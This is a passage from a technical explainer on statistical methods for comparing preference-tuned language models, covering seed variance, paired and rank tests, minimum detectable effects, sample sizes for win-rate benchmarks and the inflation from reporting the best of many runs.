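Testing two checkpoints on unlimited prompts would show which is better, but the worse method may have produced the better checkpoint. If both methods are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 1.4 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.4$, or 2.0 points. The two runs would differ by at most 3.9 points in 95% of cases.

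A new seed also changes results on individual prompts without changing the true win rate. The model from one run may win on a cooking question and lose on a coding question, while the model from the next run does the reverse. These changes average out over many prompts, as randomness in the sampled answers does, and the first term of the formula includes them.

### Measured spreads

Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct three times with SimPO and three times with GAPO, keeping each method's settings fixed. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

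| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean ± standard deviation | Seed 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 30.44 | 30.88 | 33.01 | 31.44 ± 1.37 | 32.10 |
| GAPO | 33.89 | 34.34 | 35.30 | 34.51 ± 0.72 | 35.70 |
| Gain | 3.45 | 3.46 | 2.29 | 3.07 | 3.60 |

The raw win rates over the same three seeds were 33.83 ± 1.40 for SimPO and 38.19 ± 0.48 for GAPO.

Cho and colleagues used seed 42 while developing GAPO and therefore list it separately, which avoids counting a seed that may have influenced their design choices. Their SimPO score for Mistral with that seed may be a published result rather than a new run, since their main table repeats the DPO and SimPO results of Meng and colleagues for Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the decimal.

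The three SimPO runs span 2.6 points, enough to affect other comparisons in the same paper. Cho and colleagues cite GAPO's score of 33.0 after three quarters of an epoch (one pass through the data) as a sign that it uses data more efficiently than SimPO, which scored 32.1 after a full epoch. But SimPO with seed 3 also scored 33.0 after one epoch. SimPO reached the same score after a second epoch, so this experiment cannot separate the benefit of doubling the training from the effect of a different seed.

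Oh and colleagues trained models with seeds 42, 43 and 44 and measured each model's win rate against the SFT model it started from. Each setting in the next table is one combination of model, judge and method for choosing which pairs to label. The pooled value is the square root of the variance averaged over the settings.

| Three training seeds per setting | Metric | Range of standard deviations | Pooled |
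|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, GPT-5 judges, 6 settings | win rate | 0.1 to 2.7 points | 1.5 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini judge, 6 settings | win rate | 1.0 to 5.2 | 3.0 |
| General instructions, the same 6 settings | accuracy on seven standard tests | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.1 |

The 0.1 in the first row is the smallest of the 54 win-rate spreads that Oh and colleagues report, so it is probably partly due to luck. Accuracy varied far less than win rate across the same runs. A small spread in accuracy across seeds is therefore poor evidence that a method's win rate is stable.

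Occasionally a run collapses because of its seed. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained for harmlessness on randomly chosen pairs labelled by DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, its win rate was 73.7% ± 38.7. Two runs near 96% and one near 29% would give these figures. The change in accuracy, −11.5 ± 16.0 points, is also consistent with one run losing about 30 points. Oh and colleagues attribute the largest spreads to such collapses. If one seed in ten collapses, 73% of three-seed studies will include no collapse. A collapse may not show in the win rate either. One Gemma-2B model returned empty answers to all 16 sampled prompts, yet its win rate was still above 70% according to the reward model used to train it.

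Other studies with repeated runs provide less evidence about win rates. Lin and colleagues measure accuracy, the share of questions on which a model identifies every hidden action in a sequence. Their SimPO model scored 31.8% on 200 six-step questions, averaged over two seeds, and DPO scored 30.5%, a gap of two or three questions. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) also reports mainly accuracy, for models that learn to choose among reasoning strategies. It plots win rates during training, but the error bars combine variation across evaluation batches with variation across runs, so they do not give a seed standard deviation.

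*Less Data, Better Alignment* reports a win rate of 95.7 ± 0.4%. If the 0.4 is the spread over its four training seeds, it is small partly because a win rate so close to 100% has little room to vary. The same proportional change in the odds of winning would move a win rate of 34% by about 2 points.

### How much of the spread comes from training

Each new checkpoint also generates new answers, which get new verdicts, so scores from different seeds would vary somewhat even if all the checkpoints were equally good. Meng and colleagues report a standard error of 1.4 points for a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate. In the earlier worked example, answers and verdicts supplied two thirds of the variance. If the same share applies to that standard error, they alone would give scores on the same 805 prompts a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

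The pooled standard deviation of the raw scores for SimPO and GAPO is 1.0 point, but with only six runs, its 95% interval is 0.6 to 3.0 points. After subtracting the assumed evaluation noise, the results are compatible with a $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ anywhere from zero, meaning no difference in true win rate between seeds, to a large 2.8 points.

The verdicts on single prompts would allow a better estimate. Suppose that $S$ runs answer the same $N$ prompts. Let $s^2$ be the variance of their $S$ win rates. Then subtract each run's win rate from its verdicts, compute the variance across runs on each prompt, and call the average of these variances $r^2$. If the seeds differ only in which prompts they happen to win, $s^2$ should be about $r^2/N$, so

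$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{seed}} = s^2 - \frac{r^2}{N}$$

With three seeds, $s$ must be at least 1.7 times $r/\sqrt{N}$ for the excess to be significant at the 5% level. If $r/\sqrt{N}$ is 1.1 points, the standard deviation of the three scores must be at least about 2 points.

The 3.9-point range for two single runs is still correct if 1.4 is the observed spread on a fixed prompt set. However, the formula for $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{method}}$ needs the corrected spread, because adding the observed spread to a standard error computed across prompts would count the noise from answers and verdicts twice.

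### Tests on three to five seeds

With several runs per method, each run supplies one number, its win rate. A two-sample t-test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{A} - \bar{B}}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/S}}$$

GAPO's mean raw score is 4.36 points higher than SimPO's. The standard error of this difference is $\sqrt{(0.48^2 + 1.40^2)/3}$, or 0.85 points, so $t = 4.36/0.85 = 5.1$. Because the standard deviations are estimated from so few runs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, from 2.0 to 6.7 points, with $p = 0.007$. Welch's test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, gives an interval of 1.3 to 7.4 points and $p \approx 0.02$. Under either test, GAPO's advantage on these prompts is unlikely to come from the seeds.

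All six runs used the same 805 prompts, so this interval compares the two methods only on those prompts. A claim about new prompts must also account for the error from the choice of prompts. If the models' chances of winning vary between prompts as much as the last section assumed, that error is 0.5 points, and combining the two in quadrature raises the standard error from 0.85 to 1.0. The gain is still more than four standard errors.

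The standard deviations are much less certain than the averages. An estimate from three seeds has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 6.3 times its value, so the true value for SimPO, estimated at 1.40 points, could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.8. Cho and colleagues note that GAPO varied less across runs than SimPO. If both methods had the same true spread, a ratio of standard deviations at least as large as the observed one would still occur 43% of the time for length-controlled scores and 21% of the time for raw scores.

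For each number of seeds, the third column of the table gives the smallest difference between the two methods' averages that would be significant at the 5% level in a t-test if both methods had an estimated standard deviation of 1.4 points. The last column is explained below the table.

| Seeds per method | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Smallest significant difference | Lowest possible $p$ from a rank test |
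|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 6.0 points | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 3.2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.00001 |

The t-test assumes that scores across seeds are normally distributed. A rank test avoids this assumption by using only the order of the scores. Cho and colleagues point out that the worst GAPO run beat the best SimPO run. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these one group lies entirely above the other, so equally good methods would produce this result 10% of the time. With three seeds per method, a rank test cannot give a $p$ below 0.10. The t-test's lower $p$-values depend on the normality assumption, which is reasonable when runs behave alike but fails when some seeds collapse.

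Three seeds are enough to detect large gaps between stable methods. Oh and colleagues compared choosing the pairs to label at random with an active method that picks them by the model's uncertainty and the size of its implied preference. They describe the active method's benefit as negligible in their abstract, but with GPT-5 judges on general instructions, random choice was better by 4.3 to 6.5 points, with $p$ of about 0.02 or less in each of the three comparisons.

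Researchers with only one run per method sometimes have to borrow a standard deviation from another study. The 3.9-point threshold is correct only if the standard deviation is known to be exactly 1.4 points. If the 1.4 was estimated from three seeds, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.30 and the threshold to 8.5 points. Pooling the six instruction-following settings of Oh and colleagues gives a more precise estimate of 1.5 points and a threshold of 4.7 points, provided that the new set-up has a similar spread.

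### Pairing runs by seed

Cho and colleagues also list the gain for each seed, so a paired test is possible. The three length-controlled gains are 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points, with a standard deviation of 0.67. The paired test gives a confidence interval of 1.4 to 4.7 points and $p = 0.016$, while the unpaired test on the same scores gives 0.6 to 5.5 points and $p = 0.027$.

Pairing runs by seed is valid whenever researchers fix the pairs before seeing the results, but it improves precision only if a seed affects both methods in a similar way. SimPO and GAPO learn from the same preference pairs, so one seed can give both the same data order, and an unlucky order might lower both scores. However, GAPO runs each batch through the model an extra time, so if dropout is on, it and SimPO can use different random draws from the first step, even with the same seed. KTO learns from single answers,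 so its data order has no direct counterpart in a SimPO run. In online training, the two models write different answers after the first update, so a shared seed soon does little to make their runs similar.

A paired test on three seeds estimates the spread from three differences instead of six scores, which raises the multiplier from 2.78 to 4.30. Pairing makes up for this only if the correlation between the methods' scores exceeds about 0.58. With five seeds, the threshold drops to 0.31. The correlation in the GAPO experiment is 0.99, but two unrelated sets of three numbers have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, 10% of the time. The unpaired test is therefore safer here, and it also finds a significant gain.

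If one method beats another on all three seeds, that is weak evidence that it is better. Two equally good methods would produce a clean sweep by one of them 25% of the time. A two-sided sign test reaches $p = 0.03$ only when the same method wins on six seeds out of six.

### Training seeds and decoding seeds

A decoding seed fixes the random draws used to sample answers from a trained model. Researchers can train a model once, generate answers with five decoding seeds, and truthfully report a mean and standard deviation "over five seeds". That standard deviation reflects the randomness in one checkpoint's answers, plus the judge's noise if each set of answers gets new verdicts, but not the variation between training runs.

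Suppose that variation in answers and verdicts gives one checkpoint's scores a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and that true win rates have a standard deviation of 1.0 point across training seeds. Averaging one checkpoint's scores over five decoding seeds reduces the error from answers and verdicts to $1.1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.5 points. A reader who mistook the decoding seeds for training seeds would conclude that the method's score on this prompt list has a standard error of 0.5 points. The correct standard error is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.0^2}$, or 1.1 points, and adding more decoding seeds cannot bring it below 1.0.

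A paper that reports results over several seeds may have trained a separate checkpoint with each seed or sampled repeatedly from one checkpoint. Cho and colleagues state that they trained both methods with each seed, and Oh and colleagues describe their three seeds as separate training runs. If a paper lists its seeds next to the sampling temperature and mentions no repeated training, they are more likely to be decoding seeds. Decoding seeds have almost no effect under greedy decoding, so a visible spread across seeds in that setting usually comes from repeated training or a noisy judge.

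### The cost of training more than once

Authors can object that repeated training takes too much compute. A second training run takes as much computing time as the first, while judging more answers from an existing checkpoint usually takes much less. New objectives can also be slower to train. GAPO takes about twice as long per step as SimPO, so three GAPO runs take about as long as six SimPO runs.

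The objection is weaker for the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that many of these papers base their claims on, because the researchers already train many versions of them. Cho and colleagues tested four sizes of GAPO's weight shift on each of two models. This took six runs beyond the main ones, as many as their seed experiment. On Mistral, raw win rates for the four sizes ranged from 37.0% to 38.7%. If the standard deviation across runs is 1.0 point, two single runs with the same settings can differ by 2.8 points, so these scores do not show which size is best. But the six seed runs gave good evidence for the paper's main claim.

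Oh and colleagues give timings for small-scale online training. One cycle of generating answers, choosing pairs and updating the model takes 9 seconds with random choice and 181 seconds with the active method. A run has 625 training steps, so it takes at most about 1.6 hours with random choice and 31 hours with the active method. Running time is hardly a reason to skip a third seed at 1.6 hours, but it is a more serious one at 31 hours. For models many times larger, most academic groups may be unable to do three full runs.

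Some ways of saving compute leave much of the seed noise in place. Reusing a published baseline avoids retraining the older method, but the error from its single run stays fixed. If both methods have the same seed spread, even unlimited runs of the new method would reduce the seed part of the standard error by only 29% compared with one run of each. Averaging several late checkpoints of one run takes little compute and smooths out short-term fluctuations, but those checkpoints share a starting point and most of their data order, so they cannot replace separate seeds.

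A more useful way to save compute is to repeat only the comparison that supports the main claim. This takes three to five runs each of the new objective and its strongest competitor, on one model, while the other rows of the table remain single runs. Researchers who lack the compute even for that can still present their result as a comparison of two checkpoints.

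## How large a gain a benchmark can detect

A researcher who has estimates of each source of error can calculate before an experiment how large an improvement it could detect. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. This minimum is about 5 percentage points for a comparison of two models on 805 prompts, and variation between training seeds can raise it to nearly 8.

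### From standard error to detectable gain

A test at the 5% level calls a difference significant when the observed value is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is $\delta$, the observed difference varies around $\delta$ in a bell-shaped distribution whose standard deviation is the standard error. In such a distribution, 80% of the results lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. For 80% of results to pass the threshold, $\delta$ must therefore lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

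$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \mathrm{SE} = 2.80 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

A true difference of 1.96 standard errors gives a significant result only half the time. Raising the power to 90% takes a true difference of 3.24 standard errors.

In a direct contest between two similar models, a single verdict has a variance of about 0.25, so the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. When the judge compares both models with a common reference, the variance of the paired difference is at most $r$, the share of prompts on which the two models' outcomes differ. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, use this to bound the detectable effect:

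$$\delta_{\min} \le 2.80\sqrt{\frac{r}{N}}$$

The bound was developed for comparing a language model with a compressed copy of itself, under the assumption that outputs are deterministic. It also works for sampled answers and noisy verdicts if each model gives one answer per prompt, because $r$ then includes disagreements due to chance.

| Design | 80 prompts | 500 prompts | 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
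| Direct contest, win rate near 50% | 15.7 points | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Common reference, outcomes differ on 10% of prompts | 9.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Common reference, 20% | 14.0 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Common reference, 30% | 17.2 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Common reference, 40% | 19.8 | 7.9 | 6.2 |

For a direct contest, the gain is the distance above 50%. For a common reference, it is the gap between the two win rates.

We have to guess $r$ before the evaluation. In the earlier example with SimPO and DPO, the outcomes differed on 24% of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* gives a rule of thumb, based on tests with correct answers, that the variance of the paired difference is about $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's score. At a win rate of 40%, this is also 0.24. Planning for an $r$ of 30% leaves some margin.

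A smaller $r$ does not always make a design more sensitive, because a reference that usually wins also narrows the gap between the models. In the earlier comparison of designs, a reference that both models beat about 20% of the time gave an $r$ of 23%. At that $r$, the smallest detectable gap on 805 prompts is 4.7 points. That gap corresponds to a direct win rate of nearly 57%, whereas a direct contest can detect a win rate of 55%.

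An observed gain smaller than the detectable effect can still be significant, because the detectable effect describes the test's design and is not a threshold for results. In a direct contest on 805 prompts, an observed win rate of 54% is significant, but the test would miss a true win rate of 54% about 38% of the time. It would detect a true win rate of 52% only 21% of the time, and those significant results would exaggerate the gain.

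The calculation needs adjusting for MT-Bench and Arena-Hard because their verdicts are not plain wins and losses. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, each model's mean MT-Bench score has a standard error of 0.19. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their means has the same standard error, and the smallest detectable difference is about 0.5 points on the ten-point scale. Arena-Hard's own scoring counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win, as *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes. These unequal weights make the result less precise. If half the verdicts were strong and half slight, and the strength were unrelated to the winner, 500 prompts would give the same precision as about 400 equally weighted ones, and the smallest detectable effect in a direct contest would rise from 6.3 to 7.0 points.

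### How many prompts a gain requires

Solving the formula for the number of prompts gives $N = 7.85\,\sigma_D^2/\delta^2$. Here $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the paired difference on one prompt, or of a single verdict in a direct contest, and 7.85 is the square of the unrounded value of 2.80.

| True gain | Direct contest | Common reference, outcomes differ on 30% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19,600 prompts | 23,500 prompts |
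| 2 points | 4,900 | 5,900 |
| 5 points | 785 | 940 |

AlpacaEval 2 has just enough prompts to detect a 5-point gain in a head-to-head comparison. Detecting a 2-point gain would take six times as many prompts, and a 1-point gain 24 times as many.

The same calculation applies to human votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the number of votes needed for 90% power as $n \approx 2.63/\delta^2$, where ties are discarded and the margin $\delta$ is the win rate's distance from 50%. Detecting a true win rate of 56% takes 731 votes, or about 545 at 80% power. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes on Chatbot Arena, the median margin was 32 points, which takes only 26 votes to detect. The closest tenth of pairs had margins of 8.2 points or less and needed at least 395 votes. Two versions of one base model are likely to have similarly small margins.

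Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and then calculating the sample size, but this is risky. If a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from 42% to 70%, so the required sample could be as small as 67 votes or arbitrarily large. A pilot of that size estimates the variance of the verdicts much better than the margin. It is safer to decide what gain would be worth having and use that as $\delta$.

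Lee proves that if a model's advantage is spread over many kinds of prompts, no scheme for dividing the votes among them does substantially better than dividing them in proportion to how common each kind is. If the advantage is concentrated in a few kinds, a small first round of votes can identify those kinds, and the remaining votes can be spent on them. This makes it easier to detect that the models differ, but the average over the selected prompts no longer estimates the overall win rate.

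A benchmark needs more prompts to detect the same gain when its prompts are related. With $m$ prompts per topic and a correlation of $\rho$ between the paired differences within a topic, the required number is multiplied by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Qiu tested whether pilot data can predict how much the standard deviation grows when 100 maths problems are drawn from 10 templates instead of 100 templates. A calculation based on 15 templates and the actual sampling plan predicted a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor on other templates was 3.52. These are medians over 20 repetitions, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

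### Spending the budget on more answers

Miller gives a sample-size formula that separates differences between prompts from randomness in the answers:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The two $z$ values sum to the 2.80 derived above. The term $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the difference between the models' expected scores. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of single answers' scores around those expected scores, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per prompt.

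In the first example, the answers add no noise and $\omega^2$ is 1/9. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, so Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The second example has 198 questions, the same $\omega^2$ and an answer variance of 1/6 for each model. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. An unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 6.6%, because the differences between questions remain.

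These examples contain a small error. Miller derives the 1/9 from two models whose expected scores each have a variance of 1/12 and are correlated at 0.5, but those values give $2 \times 1/12 \times (1 - 0.5)$, or 1/12. A correlation of one third would give 1/9. With 1/12, the first example needs 727 questions, and the detectable effect in the second starts at 12.9% and falls to 6.8%.

On a fixed budget, two answers per prompt are better than one if a new prompt costs more than $2w/a$ times as much as generating and judging one more answer from each model. Here $w$ is the paired prompt variance (Miller's $\omega^2$), and $a$ is the variance due to answers and verdicts, summed over the two models.

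*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for single models on programming problems, where the variance from randomness in one run was 0.28 times the variance between problems. If obtaining new problems takes no resources, one run per problem is best. The calculated optimum rises above one run when obtaining a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 generations, but because the number of runs must be whole, a second run is worthwhile only from about 7 generations.

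For similar preference-tuned models, repeating each prompt may be worthwhile at a much lower prompt cost. With the values from the earlier example, $w = 0.02$ and $a = 0.34$, a second answer per prompt is worthwhile once a new prompt costs more than about an eighth as much as an answer.

A fixed list also limits how many prompts an evaluation can use. In an experiment with 200 multiple-choice questions, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls. A strategy that only added questions stopped improving once it had used them all. A plan based on a pilot of 30 questions used the remaining questions and then varied the wording of the prompts, which roughly halved the error. Someone who has used all 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts has a similar choice between generating more answers, finding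 new prompts elsewhere and doing more training runs.

### Leaderboard gaps that fall short

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the resolution ratio is

$$q = \frac{N}{N^*}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions in the test and $N^*$ is the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. A pair counts as resolved if $q$ is at least 1, which happens when the observed gap is at least 2.80 paired standard errors.

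Among the 40 comparisons of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 11 were unresolved:

| Gap in accuracy | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

Four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten were unresolved, even though the test has 12,032 questions. Accounting for similarity within subjects raised the count to six. It also raised the number of questions needed to resolve the fourth and fifth models, which were 6.6 points apart, from 432 to 13,621. The counts also depend on the estimated correlation between models. Shifting every correlation by 0.1 in either direction left 9 to 12 of the 40 pairs unresolved on the first leaderboard and 2 to 4 of the 9 on MMLU-Pro.

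The ratio is a stricter standard than significance. For a single pair, it contains the same information as the p-value, and $q = 1$ corresponds to $p = 0.005$. The 0.46-point gap on HellaSwag, which was barely significant in the approximate test, had a ratio of about one half. If the true gap equalled the observed one, a repeat with the same number of new questions would reach significance about half the time. The result for an unresolved pair might therefore well not replicate, but Kotawala warns against reading the pair as a tie.

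To check the formula, Kotawala took three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points and drew 1,000 random samples of the prescribed size from each pair's results. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of each pair's samples, close to the planned 80%. These data are all right-or-wrong answers, so the sample sizes do not apply to judged win rates, but the formula still does if the variance of the paired verdicts is known.

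Kotawala also describes a mistake that halves the sample size. Suppose two models score 65% and 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.3. A paired test needs 1,028 questions for 80% power. A researcher with only a calculator for unpaired proportions may multiply its answer by $1 - 0.3$ to account for pairing. Kotawala reports that the formula in a standard textbook by Jacob Cohen and two widely used programs, G\*Power and R's pwr package, give 736 for these scores. Multiplying by 0.7 reduces this to 515, which would give only 51% power. The 736 is too low because it includes the variance of only one score, while the difference between two scores includes the variance of both. Before applying the correction, users can check that the unadjusted answer is close to $2 \times 7.85 \times p(1-p)/\delta^2$, which is about 1,470 here.

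Kotawala does not claim that published evaluations contain this mistake. The paper calls Miller's sample-size formula unpaired, although Miller derives it for paired data.

### Prompts, answers and seeds together

Miller's formula has no term for the training seed, so it applies to two finished checkpoints. For a claim about two methods, each trained with $S$ seeds, the variance of the difference is

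$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{w}{N} + \frac{a}{NKS} + \frac{2t}{S}$$

where $K$ is the number of answers per prompt from each run and $t$ is the variance of the true win rate across seeds. More prompts shrink the first two terms. More answers shrink only the second. More seeds shrink the second and third, because every new run also produces new answers.

Take $w = 0.2$, $a = 0.1$ and a seed standard deviation of 1.4 points, so $t = 0.014^2$. With one run per method, 805 prompts and one answer per prompt, the first two terms add up to $0.3/805 = 0.00037$ and the seed term is 0.00039. The standard error is 2.8 points and the minimum detectable effect is 7.7. Other designs give:

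| Runs per method | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 805 | 1 | 7.7 points |
| 1 | 805 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 8,050 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 805 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 805 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 8,050 | 1 | 2.9 |

Three runs per method on the original prompts can detect about as small a gain as one run per method on ten times as many prompts. Detecting a 2-point gain would take at least eight runs per method even with unlimited prompts, and with 20 runs per method it would still take about 6,500 prompts.

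The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Both methods have the same seed variance, and their runs are independent. If the older method has only one run, five runs of the new one lower the detectable effect to 6.6 points instead of 5.3.
- The advantage that a prompt gives one method is the same in every run. If it changes with the seed, part of $w$ also shrinks with more seeds, and extra runs help more than the table indicates.
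- The prompts are unrelated. Otherwise the prompt term needs the design effect.
- The variances are known. Estimating the seed variance from five runs per method adds only about 1% to the detectable effect here, because most of the remaining error comes from the prompts. A single run per method gives no estimate of it at all.
- Seeds produce roughly normal variation. A method that occasionally collapses needs many more runs.

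The split between $w$ and $a$ is also a guess. If $w$ were 0.1 and $a$ 0.2, the one-run results with one answer per prompt would stay the same, but five runs on 805 prompts would detect a gain of 4.5 points.

The seed variance matters more. The 1.4 points match the observed spread of three SimPO runs, but that spread also includes noise from answers and verdicts, so the true value may well be smaller. The next table varies this value and holds everything else fixed.

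| True seed standard deviation | One run, 805 prompts | One run, 8,050 prompts | Five runs, 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.4 points | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 1.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 1.4 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2.0 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |

Using ten times as many prompts lets a benchmark detect smaller gains than using five times as many runs does, if the standard deviation across seeds is below about 1.2 points. The measured spreads are compatible with values above and below that threshold, so we can't say in general which option is better.

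When the prompt set is small, adding prompts helps much more than adding runs. With 80 prompts, one run per method and a seed standard deviation of 1.4 points, the smallest detectable gain is 18.0 points. Using ten times as many prompts lowers it to 7.8 points, while using five runs per method on the original 80 lowers it only to 14.9. When a claim concerns two particular checkpoints, only more prompts help, because the seed term disappears. Adding prompts is often cheaper too. At the $20 per 500 prompts that Li and colleagues give for Arena-Hard, judging another 7,245 prompts costs about $290 per model, although someone has to find prompts of the same kind first.

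In some studies from other fields, differences between seeds add more noise than sampling does. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variance between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling variance. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared two kinds of neural network that learn to act in small grid worlds. Detecting a 5-point gap in success rate with 80% power would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per run, and evaluating each run three more times lowers this only to 36. The study's three-seed pilot could have supported a claimed gap only if it was about 20 points or more. Needing 43 seeds implies that the difference per seed has a standard deviation of more than 11 points, so these networks vary far more between seeds than most preference-tuned models appear to. Supporting claims about other maps would take more test maps, however many seeds were used.

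The formula also treats the judge as fixed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) adds a term for particular judges favouring particular systems, and notes that only more judges can reduce it. If the difference between two models varied across judges with a standard deviation of 2 points, using one judge would add 0.0004 to the variance, about as much as the seeds do in the example, and raise the detectable effect from 7.7 to 9.6 points. The term is necessary for a claim that one method gives better answers, but not for a claim that GPT-4 Turbo prefers it.

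### What to fix in advance and report

Zhuang and colleagues propose a five-line plan that researchers write before they see any results. Adapted to a new preference objective, it could read:

1. **Claim:** the new objective has a higher raw win rate than DPO on prompts like those in AlpacaEval 2, for one base model, with 805 prompts, five training seeds per method and one answer per prompt.
2. **Test:** two-sided, at the 5% level, with 80% power.
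3. **Assumed noise:** outcomes differ on at most 30% of prompts, and win rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 points across seeds.
4. **Minimum detectable effect:** 5.3 points.
5. **Records:** every verdict from every run, with a rule for recalculating line 4 if the assumptions prove too optimistic.

For the last line, Zhuang and colleagues use the upper end of a Wilson interval for the share of prompts on which the outcomes differ. If the upper end exceeds the assumed share, the detectable effect must be recalculated with the larger value. In the worked example with SimPO and DPO, the outcomes differed on 191 of 805 prompts. The upper end is about 27%, so an assumed share of 30% would not need to change.

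Their own study compared four models with compressed copies on four tests of 500 questions each, and the largest change in accuracy was 3.2 points. That is below the 4.0 points detectable if the answers differ on 10% of questions, but above the 2.8 points detectable if they differ on 5%. They had not kept the results for each question, so they could not tell which threshold applied.

The plan should also name the main metric, the judge's exact version, the decoding settings and when testing will stop. Researchers who add prompts until the result becomes significant will get too many false positives. Some tests allow continuous checking, but Kotawala found that they need about 2.15 times as many questions on MMLU-Pro. If the main metric is the length-controlled win rate, the standard error to multiply by 2.80 comes from the paired bootstrap described earlier.

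A useful report gives the paired difference in win rate with its confidence interval, how many prompts each model won that the other did not, and how many training runs and answers per prompt were used. Publishing the individual verdicts lets others compute other statistics.

With several runs per method, the interval should account for variation across both prompts and seeds. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) computed intervals in two ways for models that score answers, first by resampling only the prompts and then by resampling the three training seeds as well. The second method gave wider intervals, but they are probably still too narrow, because an ordinary bootstrap of three runs understates the variance between runs by a third on average.

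Zhuang and colleagues recommend describing an effect below the detectable size as "not power-distinguishable at this sample size" rather than as small. To claim that two methods are equally good, researchers need to fix a margin in advance and show that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. With a margin of 2 points in a direct contest, they would need about 5,400 prompts for an 80% chance of showing this, even if the two models were exactly equal.

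A very precise design can detect gains too small to matter in practice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* gives the example of two models with a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each question correctly. Enough repeated answers will make even this small difference statistically significant, so researchers also need to state how large a gain would matter.

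## How choosing the best result inflates reported gains

A power calculation assumes that researchers pick one comparison before they see any results, but they often train many models and report the best one. Noise raises some scores and lowers others, and the highest score is usually one that it raised. That score is therefore too high on average, even if every measurement was unbiased.

### The expected best of equal candidates

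Suppose that $k$ models are equally good, and that each score is their common true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. Measure the noise in standard deviations. The highest score lies below $x$ only if all $k$ scores do, which has probability $\Phi(x)^k$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single draw lies below $x$. With $\varphi$ for the density of a single draw, the expected highest score is

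$$e_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

| Candidates | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations | With 1.4 points of independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5 |

When 20 models are equally good, the highest-scoring one has a measured win rate 2.6 points above its true win rate. Increasing the number of models to 100 adds only another 0.9 points, so a small search produces much of the inflation of a large one.

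Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing the highest score is still useful. If true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the highest-scoring of 20 candidates will on average score 3.2 points above the mean. Of that lead, 1.1 points come from better quality and 2.1 from noise.

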